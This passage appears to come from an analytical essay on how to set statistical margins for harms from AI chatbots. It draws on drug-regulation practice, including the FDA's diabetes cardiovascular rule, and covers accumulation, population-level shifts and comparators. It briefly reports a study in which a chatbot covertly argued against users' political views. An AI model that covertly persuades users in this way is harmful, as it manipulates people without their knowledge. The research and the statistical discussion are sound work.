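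Two papers report thresholds without claiming that they measure importance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a non-significant result only as evidence that any effect is smaller than the study could detect, which in one case means smaller than 0.335 SD. The paper describes this figure as too optimistic because the 195 test items came from only 75 prompts. Counting prompts instead of items would raise the figure to about 0.54 SD. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its results would have passed and describes these margins as bounds on the effect, not as proof of equivalence. One of the margins is 0.427 SD, which the paper treats as inconclusive.

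None of the reasons above refers to effects on a system's users. Such reasons may be enough for choosing between two models, but they would not be enough to show that a product is harmless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also notes that its bounds do not limit how far smaller effects could build up when an AI process runs repeatedly.

### Whether small effects add up

Psychologists have argued about this for decades. In 1985 Robert Abelson made the best-known case for taking small effects seriously, using baseball. A batting average is the share of a player's attempts that produce a hit. Suppose the average player succeeds 27% of the time, and players' true abilities vary with an SD of 2.5 percentage points. The share of the variation in a single attempt that skill explains is

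0.025² / (0.27 × 0.73) ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.056. By Cohen's benchmarks this is not even small. But a regular player bats hundreds of times a season, and luck averages out while skill does not. Over 500 attempts, skill explains about 61% of the variation in players' batting averages.

In 2019 David Funder and Daniel Ozer argued that a correlation of 0.05 is very small for explaining a single event but can have real consequences fairly soon if the event keeps recurring. In 2022 Friedrich Götz and colleagues went further and called small effects "the indispensable foundation" of a cumulative psychological science.

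In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, a reply from the same year, Primbs and Pennington worry that researchers could use this argument to justify the importance of any small effect. They want claims of importance backed by evidence, or at least by reasoning that someone could prove wrong, and they think "small" and "large" mean little outside a particular context. *Not all effects are indispensable*, by Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, discusses the claim that effects grow in importance through repetition or large populations. It warns that psychologists who used to dismiss small effects automatically may now accept them just as automatically. It asks researchers to consider what might counteract an effect as well as what might amplify it, and to explain their reasoning so that others can check it.

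Abelson's example meets this standard. A player brings the same skill to every attempt, and hits add up by definition. With a chatbot, we usually don't know whether the effects of separate conversations add up. If each conversation permanently lowered a person's mood by 0.01 SD, 100 conversations would lower it by 1 SD. If 10% of the accumulated drop wore off before each new conversation, the total would level off at 0.01 / (1 − 0.9), or 0.1 SD. If half wore off, it would level off at 0.02 SD. People might also get used to the chatbot, so that later conversations had no effect, or become more sensitive to it.

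Researchers cannot distinguish between these cases with a trial of one conversation, even with a million people in each arm. They would have to follow people over many conversations and measure how the effect changes. I think Anvari and colleagues are right that claims of accumulation need evidence, but so does the assumption that effects fade. A company that sets a loose margin for one conversation because it assumes the harm will wear off could test that assumption.

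Across a population, the number of extra crises grows in proportion to the number of conversations, whether or not any individual's risk builds up over time. This assumes only that the average risk per conversation stays the same as use grows.

### From one person to a population

A threshold of 0.3 points on the mood questionnaire is a reasonable way to judge whether a typical user would feel any different, but it doesn't show whether the total effect across all users is negligible.

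A small shift in everyone's mood can matter even if nobody notices it, because it makes extreme cases more common. If scores for negative feelings follow a bell curve with an SD of 0.7 points, raising every score by 0.28 points, just under the margin, would put about 32,000 extra users per million more than 2 SD above the original average.

Some harms are also invisible to the people they affect. Nobody can feel their risk of a crisis rising from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. A chatbot that changed the vote of one user in 200 could decide a close election, even though the other 199 would have nothing to notice and the one who switched might not know why.

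The anchor question also doesn't account for scale. It gives the same 0.3 points whether a chatbot has a thousand users or a billion, and whether a person uses it once or every day. Setting a margin for a population also requires knowing how many interactions there will be and how long their effects last, and deciding how much total harm is acceptable.

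## How drug regulators set margins for benefit and for harm

Drug regulators have long had to decide how much total harm is acceptable, because millions of people may take a drug they approve. They set some margins to limit how much less benefit a new drug may provide than an existing one, and others to limit how much extra harm it may do. Earlier trials supply much of the information needed to set a margin on lost benefit. A margin on extra harm depends mostly on a judgment about acceptable risk and is the closer model for most harms from AI systems.

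### How much of an existing drug's benefit may be lost

When a serious disease already has an effective treatment, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical. Researchers therefore compare a new drug with the existing one and try to show that the new drug is not much worse. Since nobody in the trial takes a placebo, they must use earlier trials to work out whether the new drug is better than a placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines two quantities for this in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). M1 is the entire effect of the existing drug over placebo. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be acceptable, and it is usually used as the margin.

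A drug that falls short of the existing one by less than M1 still does some good, so M2 can never be larger than M1. The European Medicines Agency illustrates the calculation with an invented example:

1. Pool the earlier trials of the existing drug against placebo. They show a benefit of 13 points on some scale, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16.
2. Take the bottom of the interval, 10, as M1, in case the true benefit is smaller than the estimate.
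3. Decide how much of the benefit the new drug must preserve. If the answer is at least 60%, the margin is (1 − 0.6) × 10, or 4 points.
4. Compare the new drug with the existing one, and check that the 95% interval rules out a loss of 4 points or more.

In the example, the new drug does 5 points better than the old one, with an interval from 1 point worse to 11 points better, so it passes. Even a drug that was truly 4 points worse would beat placebo by about 6 points if the old drug works as well as it used to. Regulators call this condition the constancy assumption. It can fail, for example, if today's patients are less ill or their other treatments have improved. Requiring the new drug to preserve 60% of the benefit leaves some room for such changes.

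The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, an existing drug, streptokinase, had cut the death rate by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, and the low end of the interval around that estimate was 2.1. Reteplase had to keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so its trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 or more points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

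Heart trials now usually require a new treatment to keep at least half of the existing treatment's benefit. The FDA says that requiring more might be clinically reasonable but would usually make the trial too large to run. The European Medicines Agency does not accept a preserved share of the benefit as a clinical justification by itself. If a drug saves 20 of every 100 patients, a replacement that keeps half of that benefit would result in 10 more deaths per 100 patients.

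### Whether the trial could have found a difference

Two treatments can also look similar because the trial lacked assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference if there is one. Two painkillers will seem equally good if most patients forget to take them, or if neither drug works on the kind of pain those patients have. In either case, ruling out even a tiny difference between them is not evidence that the drugs are equally good.

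The most direct check is to add a placebo arm. If the existing drug beats the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the trial can evidently detect an effect of that size. Where a placebo arm is impossible, the European Medicines Agency expects researchers to compare their trial with the earlier ones on patient response, missing data and protocol violations.

Studies of chatbots and mood are especially prone to this problem. The FDA lists depression, anxiety and insomnia among the conditions for which even well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. A trial that could miss the effect of a working antidepressant could also miss a chatbot's effect on mood. Researchers can test for this by adding an arm with a known effect. In a trial about political opinions, they might show one group a message that reliably shifted opinions in earlier studies,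 and check that their questionnaire detects the shift.

The measured difference between groups also shrinks when people don't stay in their assigned arm. Suppose researchers ask one group to use a chatbot for a month and another to avoid chatbots, and using one lowers mood by 0.05 SD. If 80% of the first group use a chatbot and 40% of the other group do so anyway, the expected difference between the groups is (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.05, or 0.02 SD. With a margin of 0.03 SD, a large enough trial would conclude that any harm is below the margin, although the harm to each user is 0.05 SD. The European Medicines Agency says that researchers should not ignore this switching in the analysis. Excluding everyone who switched creates a different bias, because people who ignore instructions may differ from people who follow them.

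### The diabetes-drug rule

A margin for harm usually has no M1, since there is no existing benefit to preserve. The FDA's guidance on M1 and M2 does not cover safety. The European agency says that a safety margin needs a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk, but does not say how large an increase is acceptable. In 2008 the FDA set a numerical limit on that increase for one group of drugs.

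The FDA approves drugs for type 2 diabetes mainly on evidence that they lower blood sugar. But people with diabetes already have a higher risk of heart disease, and by 2008 several studies had suggested that some treatments raised that risk further. An FDA background document (2018) describes the findings that caused concern. In pooled trials, 35 of 2,374 patients taking the drug muraglitazar (1.47%) died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 (0.67%) in the control groups. In the ACCORD trial, 257 patients died under intensive treatment to lower blood sugar and 203 under standard treatment.

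A 2007 analysis of 42 trials of rosiglitazone, which had been on the market since 1999, set off the strongest reaction. Turner (2020) recounts the episode in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*. In the analysis, the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with the drug (95% interval 3% to 98%). Many researchers criticized its methods, including Turner, who testified against it, and FDA advisers voted 22 to 1 to keep the drug on sale. The trials that companies ran before approval could not settle such questions because few heart attacks occurred in them. These trials typically lasted three to six months, and some excluded people with serious heart disease.

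In July 2008, most members of an FDA advisory panel thought it reasonable to require an upper bound of 1.2 to 1.4 on the risk ratio. This is the risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event with the drug, divided by the risk without it. That December the FDA issued *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), which set two thresholds:

- Before approval, a company had to show that the upper bound was below 1.8, which rules out an increase in risk of 80% or more.
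- If the upper bound was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

These were formally recommendations, but the FDA applied them to every new drug for type 2 diabetes, whether or not there were signs of a problem. The guidance does not explain the choice of 1.8 and 1.3. The two thresholds let a company start selling a drug before it had enough data to meet the stricter one, which requires about five times as many events.

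The FDA did not treat an upper bound below 1.8 as enough by itself, and warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would still not be reassuring. The lower bound would then be about 1.25 or higher, so the drug would pass the test despite clearly raising the risk.

The FDA also wanted companies to enroll older and sicker patients, so that enough events would occur to measure the risk. It wanted an independent committee to judge each event without knowing which drug the patient took. The resulting trials were far larger than earlier ones. One of them, SAVOR-TIMI, followed 16,492 people for a median of 2.1 years, and nearly 80% of them already had cardiovascular disease.

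By 2018, such trials had finished for eight drugs. None had shown an excess cardiovascular risk, and some had shown a benefit. In 2016 the FDA approved one of the drugs, empagliflozin, for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death. The case against rosiglitazone had also weakened. Turner describes how the FDA restricted the drug in 2010, lifted the restrictions in 2013 after a re-examination of a large trial, and dropped the remaining special requirements in 2015.

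The FDA then asked its advisers whether to keep the rule. According to the *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019), they voted 10 to 9 that companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable risk for every new diabetes drug, even one with no warning signs. They did not agree on the values of 1.8 and 1.3. Most wanted to replace the two-step process, and many supported a single threshold before approval, such as 1.5.

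In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the rule. Its draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), specifies how many people must take the drug before approval, and for how long, rather than a general risk ratio to rule out. Total exposure must be at least 4,000 patient-years, with 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two. The draft also sets minimum numbers for older patients and for those with heart or kidney disease. If a particular concern arises, the FDA may still ask for enough events to exclude a meaningful risk.

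Requiring a certain amount of data still sets a rough threshold. Suppose the drug group and the comparison group each have 4,000 patient-years of data, and 2% of patients a year have a heart attack, have a stroke or die of cardiovascular causes. There would be about 160 events in total. For a harmless drug, the upper bound would then typically be about 1.36, which meets the old standard for approval but not the later one. *Clinical Development Approaches and Statistical Methodologies to Prospectively Assess the Cardiovascular Risk* (2015) notes that the European Medicines Agency's 2012 guideline for diabetes drugs was similar to the FDA's but defined no risk margins.

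The rule may still have been necessary. Nobody could have known in 2008 what the trials would find, and the rule may have discouraged companies from developing riskier drugs, which the completed trials would not show. The advisers generally agreed that it had been good for patients and doctors, partly because the trials revealed benefits that nobody had been required to look for.

### Ratios and absolute differences

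A ratio of 1.3 allows just under 30% more events than would otherwise occur. The number of extra cases therefore depends on how common the event already is:

extra cases = number of people × baseline risk × (ratio − 1)

| Baseline risk per year | Risk at a ratio of 1.3 | Extra cases per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 3 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 30 |
| 4% | 5.2% | 120 |

The margin is the same in every row, but it allows 40 times as many extra cases in the last row as in the first. So a chatbot popular with people who are already in distress could cause many more crises than one with a typical audience and still meet the same ratio.

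Regulators often use ratios anyway, because a drug's relative effect tends to change less than its absolute effect when the baseline risk changes. Death rates after heart attacks were falling even among patients on placebo, so the FDA could no longer assume that streptokinase would cut the rate by 2.1 percentage points. For tenecteplase, a later clot-dissolving drug, the FDA switched to a ratio, and the trial had to rule out a death rate 14% higher than with the existing drug, alteplase.

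An absolute margin becomes too loose when the baseline turns out lower than expected. *Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials* (Li, Quartagno and colleagues, 2021) discusses pneumonia trials with a margin of 10 percentage points for deaths. If only 10% of patients die on the standard treatment, that margin would allow the death rate to double.

The scale can even decide whether a treatment passes. Li and colleagues reanalyzed a fertility trial whose designers expected a 40% success rate with the standard treatment and would accept 27.5% with a new one. That margin can be written as a difference of 12.5 percentage points, a ratio of success rates (0.69) or a ratio of failure rates (1.21). One of the new treatments passed on the ratio of success rates but failed on the other two scales. Researchers therefore need to fix the scale in advance along with the margin.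 For a widely used AI system, an absolute difference is more useful because it determines how many more people are hurt, though researchers can also report the ratio.

### How researchers justify their margins

Outside the regulators' own examples, researchers often give weak reasons for their margins. Rehal, Morris and colleagues (2016), in *Non-inferiority trials*, reviewed 168 trials published in leading medical journals between 2010 and 2015. Of these, 98% stated the margin, but fewer than half justified it, even though the reviewers counted any attempt as a justification. Only 17% gave clinical grounds, often vaguely worded, and 8% relied on earlier trials or statistical reviews. The new treatment was found non-inferior in 79% of the trials.

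Margins also vary widely when the outcome is death. Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, cite a review of 67 trials in which death was the outcome or part of it. The margins averaged 2.8% and ranged from 0.4% to 19%. Willems and colleagues interpret the 19% as a share of the standard treatment's benefit, so if the treatment saves 10 of every 100 patients, the margin permits up to 1.9 extra deaths per 100 patients. If the 19% were a difference in death rates, it would permit up to 19 extra deaths per 100. A percentage therefore defines a margin only if researchers say what it is a percentage of.

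Willems and colleagues are involved in a trial that tests whether some heart patients can safely do without an implanted defibrillator. About 4.75% of patients with the device die each year, and the trial's margin is a death-rate ratio of 1.336. The trial would fail if the observed death rate without the device were more than about 11% higher, or roughly half a percentage point a year. But passing would rule out only an increase of 33.6% or more, so the true increase could be as large as 1.6 percentage points a year. The margin is also slightly larger than the defibrillator's entire benefit in earlier research, so by the FDA's logic for new drugs, it would be too wide to show that treatment without the device preserves any of that benefit.

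Willems and colleagues argue that patients should help decide how much extra risk is acceptable. People often accept a somewhat higher risk of death to avoid a burdensome treatment, so a doctor who rules out that choice may be patronizing them. A margin so narrow that hardly any trial could meet it may also leave patients with an older treatment that is worse in other ways.

Researchers often choose a wide margin because a narrower one would require too many participants. The European Medicines Agency rejects this reasoning. It says that if no feasible trial could exclude a relevant difference, researchers should admit that they cannot meet the expected standard, rather than adopt an arbitrary margin because it is achievable. The FDA accepts half the benefit in heart trials, partly because a stricter margin would make them infeasible, and this is hard to reconcile with the European advice.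 So is the similar argument for a 0.2 SD margin in the study of AI-written exam questions. The stakes in that study were low, but a company could use the same argument to justify a wide margin for mental health crises.

The European agency is also strict about using a product's advantages to justify a wider margin. A drug that is easier to take may be worth a small loss of benefit, but the company must demonstrate the advantage and weigh it afterward rather than assume it when setting the margin. The FDA is more flexible and may allow a wider margin for a drug with fewer serious side effects.

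### The smallest difference that matters to patients

The European Medicines Agency says that the margin is distinct from the minimal clinically important difference and expects the margin to be smaller. Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018), in *Superiority and non-inferiority*, argue that the two are the same. They say that a trial meant to show that a treatment is better should be planned around the smallest difference worth having, and they see no good reason for that difference to change size when the aim is to rule it out. Their argument concerns public health research, not drug approval.

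Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, argues that researchers who usually treat an advantage of 0.15 SD as noteworthy would be irrational to dismiss a difference of similar size in a non-inferiority trial. By the same reasoning, a company that advertised a 0.15 SD improvement in its users' well-being could not call a 0.15 SD decline negligible.

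Part of the disagreement comes from using the same name for the change a single patient notices, as in the anchor method, and the difference between two group averages. Axelsson cites a review in which the values for patient questionnaires were typically 0.25 to 0.50 SD. An average decline of even 0.25 SD could hide serious harm to a minority, so a margin of that size would be too loose for a widely used product. Dunn and colleagues have a stronger case if experts and patients have directly judged the difference between the groups. Even then, a trial that only just passes could be compatible with a harm barely smaller than one everybody agrees is important.

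### Drift across successive products

Small losses in quality can add up over successive non-inferiority trials. If drug B is slightly worse than A, and C is slightly worse than B, each may pass a test against its predecessor even though C is unacceptably worse than A. Critics of these trials call this biocreep. Axelsson recommends choosing the comparator conservatively to guard against it.

AI companies can release several models a year, so the losses could add up quickly. Suppose the margin is 0.02 SD and each new model lowers users' mood by 0.01 SD compared with the one before. After ten releases, mood is 0.1 SD lower than with the original model, or five times the margin, although every release passed its test. Risk ratios multiply, so eight releases that each raise the risk of a crisis by 10% would more than double it (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), even though each increase is well within a margin of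 1.3.

This drift is not inevitable, because some models will be safer than their predecessors and may offset the losses. But a series of passed tests cannot show that this has happened. The losses seem more likely to accumulate if a company keeps training its models toward a goal that conflicts with users' well-being, such as maximizing chat time.

A company could prevent undetected drift by testing every release against the same comparator, such as an early model with good evidence of safety. It would need to run the old model alongside the new one rather than rely on past results, because users and their habits change, so the constancy assumption may no longer hold. Alternatively, it could divide a fixed allowance among its releases. Spreading 0.02 SD over ten models leaves 0.002 SD for each, but a margin ten times smaller requires about 100 times as many participants.

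### What carries over to AI systems

M1 and M2 are useful when an AI system replaces something with a proven benefit. If a clinic wants to offer a therapy chatbot instead of sessions with a therapist, it can estimate the benefit of the sessions from earlier trials and decide how much of that benefit it is acceptable for patients to lose. The method does not help with most questions about general chatbots, such as whether they make people lonelier or more confident in false beliefs. For these questions, as with the diabetes drugs, someone has to decide how much added harm is acceptable.

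An AI company could borrow three practices from the diabetes rule. It could include enough vulnerable people in its trials to measure the risk to them, have independent reviewers judge possible crises without knowing who used the chatbot, and set a looser margin for a limited release than for a full one. Suppose a crisis would follow one conversation in 10,000 even if the chatbot had no effect, and the early tests rule out only risk ratios of 1.8 or more. Limiting the first release to 10 million conversations would keep the extra crises below 800, whereas the same ratio would allow up to 96,000 over 1.2 billion conversations.

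A trial's result is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a drug. A company can change its chatbot at any time, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval. Patients usually take a diabetes drug for one purpose, so doctors can weigh its risks against a known benefit. People use the same chatbot for everything from recipes to advice during a crisis, so a benefit in one use does not obviously justify a harm in another.

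Drug trials usually have an obvious comparator, since the European Medicines Agency generally wants researchers to compare a new drug's risks with those of the best available treatment. An AI system has several reasonable comparators, each suited to a different question.

| Comparator | What a pass would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Using the system adds little harm | People in this arm may use an AI system anyway |
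| Search engine | The system does little more harm than searching online | Searching may itself be harmful, and results may include AI answers |
| Human professional | Replacing the professional does little harm | Many users would not have seen a professional |
| Previous model | The update does little additional harm | The previous model may be harmful, and small losses can accumulate |

The right comparator depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release an update needs to compare the update with the previous model, while a school deciding whether to allow chatbots at all needs a comparison with no AI. A system that reads medical scans, as in the mammography trial covered in a later section, should be compared with the doctors who would otherwise read them.

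The choice also affects who has to prove what. Dunn and colleagues describe two HIV trials that compared a newer drug, raltegravir, with older ones. In both, patients on raltegravir did slightly better, by 1.8 and 4.2 percentage points, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers trying to show that raltegravir was not much worse concluded that it was an acceptable alternative, while those trying to show that it was better concluded that switching had no advantage. Similarly, a trial that finds little difference between a chatbot and a human adviser could support replacing the adviser or keeping them, depending on which one people treat as the default.

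Researchers also have to decide what people in the comparison arm may do. In the diabetes trials, patients on placebo could still take most other drugs for their blood sugar, so the trials measured the effect of adding one more drug to ordinary care. A chatbot trial in which the comparison arm may use any other AI system would likewise measure the effect of adding one more chatbot. The difference between the arms could be close to zero even if chatbots in general do considerable harm, because people in both arms would be exposed to that harm.

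## From a tolerable total to a margin per interaction

Deciding how many extra crises a year would be too many is easier than judging whether a chatbot is safe enough when each interaction adds a one-in-a-billion risk of a crisis. Dividing the yearly limit by the number of interactions per year gives the margin for one interaction. The next section covers how to choose the limit.

### Rare events

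Suppose that N interactions take place in a year and that each adds a probability δ of some harmful event. The expected number of extra events is N × δ. If each event has a severity of h, then

total harm = N × δ × h

and if H is the largest tolerable total, the margin is

δ = H / (N × h)

H and h have to use the same unit. If H is a number of events, h is 1. If H is 1,000 lost years of healthy life and each event causes the loss of ten years, the limit is 100 events.

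A hypothetical system has one billion interactions a day and a tolerable total of 100 serious events a year. It has 365 billion interactions a year, so δ is 100 / 365 billion, or about 2.7 in ten billion. That allows one extra event every three or four days.

This margin is far stricter than the risk ratios in the diabetes rule. Suppose a crisis would follow one interaction in a million even if the system had no effect, which comes to 365,000 crises a year. Another 100 would give a risk ratio of 1.00027. A ratio of 1.3 would allow almost 110,000 more.

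Researchers already use the same multiplication to predict harm. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gives models the same prompts many times to estimate how often they fail, and uses that rate to predict the number of failures under sustained use. These failures are bad responses, such as harmful or garbled ones, and need not hurt anyone. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates the harm itself for copyright claims against a medium-sized platform. It multiplies the share of queries that try to trick a model into copying protected work, the model's failure rate and the chance that a failure leads to a penalty, which gives about a one in ten million chance of a penalty per query. With about 3.6 million queries a year and damages of about $30,000 per case, the expected cost is roughly $10,000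 a year.

The formula can also be solved for quantities other than δ. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply it to cyberattacks, with N as the number of attempted attacks a year. They estimate that, to keep the added damage from a model capable of carrying out a whole intrusion below $1 billion a year, a company would have to restrict access to about 1.5% of the exposure under public access. They call this figure illustrative because it depends on their own guesses about attack volumes and success rates. They took the $1 billion from a California law and warn that the law applies it to a single incident, while their totals cover a year. Deriving a margin carries the same risk of mismatch, because H and N must cover the same period and the same harms.

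N × δ is the expected number of events per year, and the actual number will vary. If events are independent and the expected number is 100, more than 120 will occur in about 2% of years. To keep the chance of exceeding 100 to 2.5%, the expected number would have to be about 82, which makes the margin 18% smaller. Events may also cluster, for example after a faulty update that reaches every user on the same day. Clustering does not change the expected total, but it raises the totals in the worst years.

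### Shifts in an average

When a system slightly worsens everyone's mood, there are no events to count. One solution is to pick a threshold on the mood scale, such as the score at which doctors would suspect depression, and work out how many more people end up beyond it.

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is t SD above the average. If everyone's score rises by a small amount d, the people who cross the threshold are those who were already within d of it. Their share of the population is about

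d × φ(t)

where φ is the normal density, or the height of the bell curve. At the midpoint the height is 0.399, so a shift of 0.01 SD moves about 0.4% of people across, from 50% to 50.4%. At a threshold that 1% of people exceed, t is 2.33 and the height is only 0.0267. The same shift then moves about 2.7 people in 10,000.

| Share already beyond the threshold | t | Extra people per million for a 0.01 SD shift | Increase in the number beyond it |
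|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4,000 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1,800 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 270 | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 4 | 4.0% |

A more extreme threshold has fewer people crossing it, but they are a larger addition to the group already beyond it.

To get a margin, we divide the tolerable share of extra people by φ(t). Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and a regulator would tolerate another 1,000 people beyond the 1% threshold, where φ(t) is 0.0267. That is one user in 100,000, so the margin is 0.00001 / 0.0267, or about 0.0004 SD. A trial with a million people in each arm has a standard error more than three times the margin. A later section covers how much data such margins require.

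The approximation is less accurate for larger shifts. A shift of 0.1 SD moves 5.2 people in 10,000 beyond 3 SD, as in the example in the first section, but d × φ(t) gives only 4.4.

Real outcomes may not follow a bell curve either. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the same effects in SDs and in percentage points. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. Some used a version that covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

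The quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD and the open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. The formula gives its largest values at the midpoint, and even there these shifts would carry only about 1.4% and 14% of people across. When Velez and colleagues recoded one question as a yes-or-no vote, the observed changes were 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point change fits the formula, given its wide interval. The 21-point change is about 1.5 times what the formula predicts, and even the lower end of its 95% interval, 16.9 points, is above the prediction. One possible reason is that people answered on five-point scales and the researchers counted neutral answers as votes against, so many people may have been one step from switching. When a particular threshold matters, counting the people who cross it is safer than inferring the number from an average.

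### Whether harms add up

Multiplying by N treats every event as equally bad, however many others there are. That is a reasonable start for deaths or mental health crises, but it works poorly for votes, because a small shift matters only in a close election. The total number of votes moved is the same whether they were in one close contest or spread across a hundred safe ones.

The formula also uses the same δ for every interaction, so only the number of interactions matters. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that accumulation is more than a count of small failures. An answer may seem more credible when a chatbot repeats it, and a request may be more persuasive once the user trusts the chatbot. Details that someone shares in separate conversations can reveal more when combined. The order matters too, since a later response can correct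 an earlier mistake.

Li and colleagues take these mechanisms largely from research on social media and offer them as hypotheses about chatbots, not proven effects. If the hypotheses are right, a trial of new users could give a δ that is too low for people who have used the system for years. The total would still equal N times the average added risk, but researchers would have to measure that average across the whole range of users, including long-term ones.

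### Repeated conversations with one person

Small shifts in one person's mood or beliefs may build up or fade, as an earlier section explained, and the margin depends on which happens. If a fraction r of the effect is left when the next conversation begins, n conversations that each add d produce a total shift of

d × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

The accumulated shift levels off at d / (1 − r) if r is less than 1, and equals n × d if nothing wears off. A limit of D on the lasting shift therefore gives a margin of D × (1 − r) for one conversation. The table uses D = 0.02 SD.

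| Fraction retained between conversations | Total shift, as a multiple of one conversation's effect | Margin for one conversation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0002 |
| 1 (no decay), after 1,000 conversations | 1,000 | 0.00002 |

The margins differ by a factor of 500, so a company that guesses r can end up with almost any margin it likes.

A side experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a rough estimate of r for one kind of attitude. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented either a favorable or a balanced view. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, and about 60% of that shift (0.101 SD) remained three weeks later. If such effects fade at a steady rate, having a conversation like this every three weeks would produce a total shift that levels off at 2.5 times the effect of one conversation. The multiple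 would be about 6 for weekly conversations and about 42 for daily ones, so heavy users would need a much smaller margin per interaction than occasional users. Both measurements are imprecise, though, and the true fraction could be much lower than 60% or close to 100%. The calculation also assumes that every conversation is as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely when the argument is the same.

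The main experiment tested for accumulation more directly and found no clear sign of it. In the weekly surveys, the estimated effect stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD with no upward trend. Velez and colleagues also used earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opening to raise basic income with each person. The third of users with the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views did not shift more.

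This is weak evidence against accumulation, because even the most exposed third averaged only 1.9 persuasive conversations in eight weeks. If the effect were proportional to the number of conversations, the most exposed third would have shifted by about 0.05 SD and the least exposed third by about 0.02 SD. The study was too small to detect that 0.03 SD gap.

Some effects may appear only with repetition. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks, while a separate group of 1,506 talked to one once. A single conversation had no detectable effect on emotional health. After a month, people assigned to emotional topics had worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 SD. If that effect built up evenly over 21 sessions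 and did not fade, each conversation contributed about 0.003 SD, which is too small for a study of this size to detect after a single session.

Compared with the single-conversation group, people who discussed politics did better and those who discussed their emotions did about the same, so the difference between the two may not be a harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity, although they did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

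Outcomes in the same study also moved in opposite directions. At first, people who used a version of the model that behaved more like a friend rated it 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than others rated a colder version, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and grew faster with the friendlier versions. No single value of r fits both patterns, so researchers need to measure accumulation separately for each harm.

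### When severity varies

With several kinds of harm, the products of probability and severity have to share one allowance:

δ₁h₁ + δ₂h₂ + … ≤ H / N

In the hypothetical example, suppose a minor event is one fiftieth as bad as a serious one. The allowance of 100 serious events could then cover 50 serious events and 2,500 minor ones. Testing each kind of harm against the full allowance would let the total harm reach several times that allowance.

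A system can also make events worse without making them more common. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by comparing the product of the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success, any of which can change, with and without AI. Suppose a chatbot causes no extra crises, but makes each of the 365,000 that would happen anyway 1% more severe. Then δ is zero, but the added harm is equivalent to 3,650 extra crises, more than 36 times the limit.

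An average severity can also hide a few extreme cases. *SHARP* (2026) scores language models on social harms such as bias, by their average risk and by their average over the worst 5% of cases. Models with similar average risk differed sharply in the worst 5%. One catastrophe and a thousand minor incidents may have the same expected total harm, but people may reasonably want a separate limit on catastrophes.

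### Who the average represents

A margin on the average risk does not limit the risk to any particular person. In the hypothetical example, suppose that only one conversation in ten million carries any added risk, perhaps because the person is in acute distress. That would be 36,500 conversations a year. Each could carry an added risk of 1 in 365, which few people would accept for themselves, and the average would still be within the margin.

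Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, find that much of the danger from a language model comes from the few queries most likely to produce a bad response. Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions, so a test can easily miss the worst ones.

The conversion for averages has the same weakness, because d × φ(t) assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount. Suppose instead that a random 1% of users shift by a full SD and the rest do not change. The average shift is still 0.01 SD, but about 8 people in 10,000 now cross the 1% threshold instead of 2.7. If the affected users all started within one SD of the threshold, 100 in 10,000 would cross it.

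Kirk and colleagues found, for example, that the friendlier versions of the model had no average effect on emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05 SD). But for every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers treat this as a possible sign of dependency, though it is not a clinical diagnosis.

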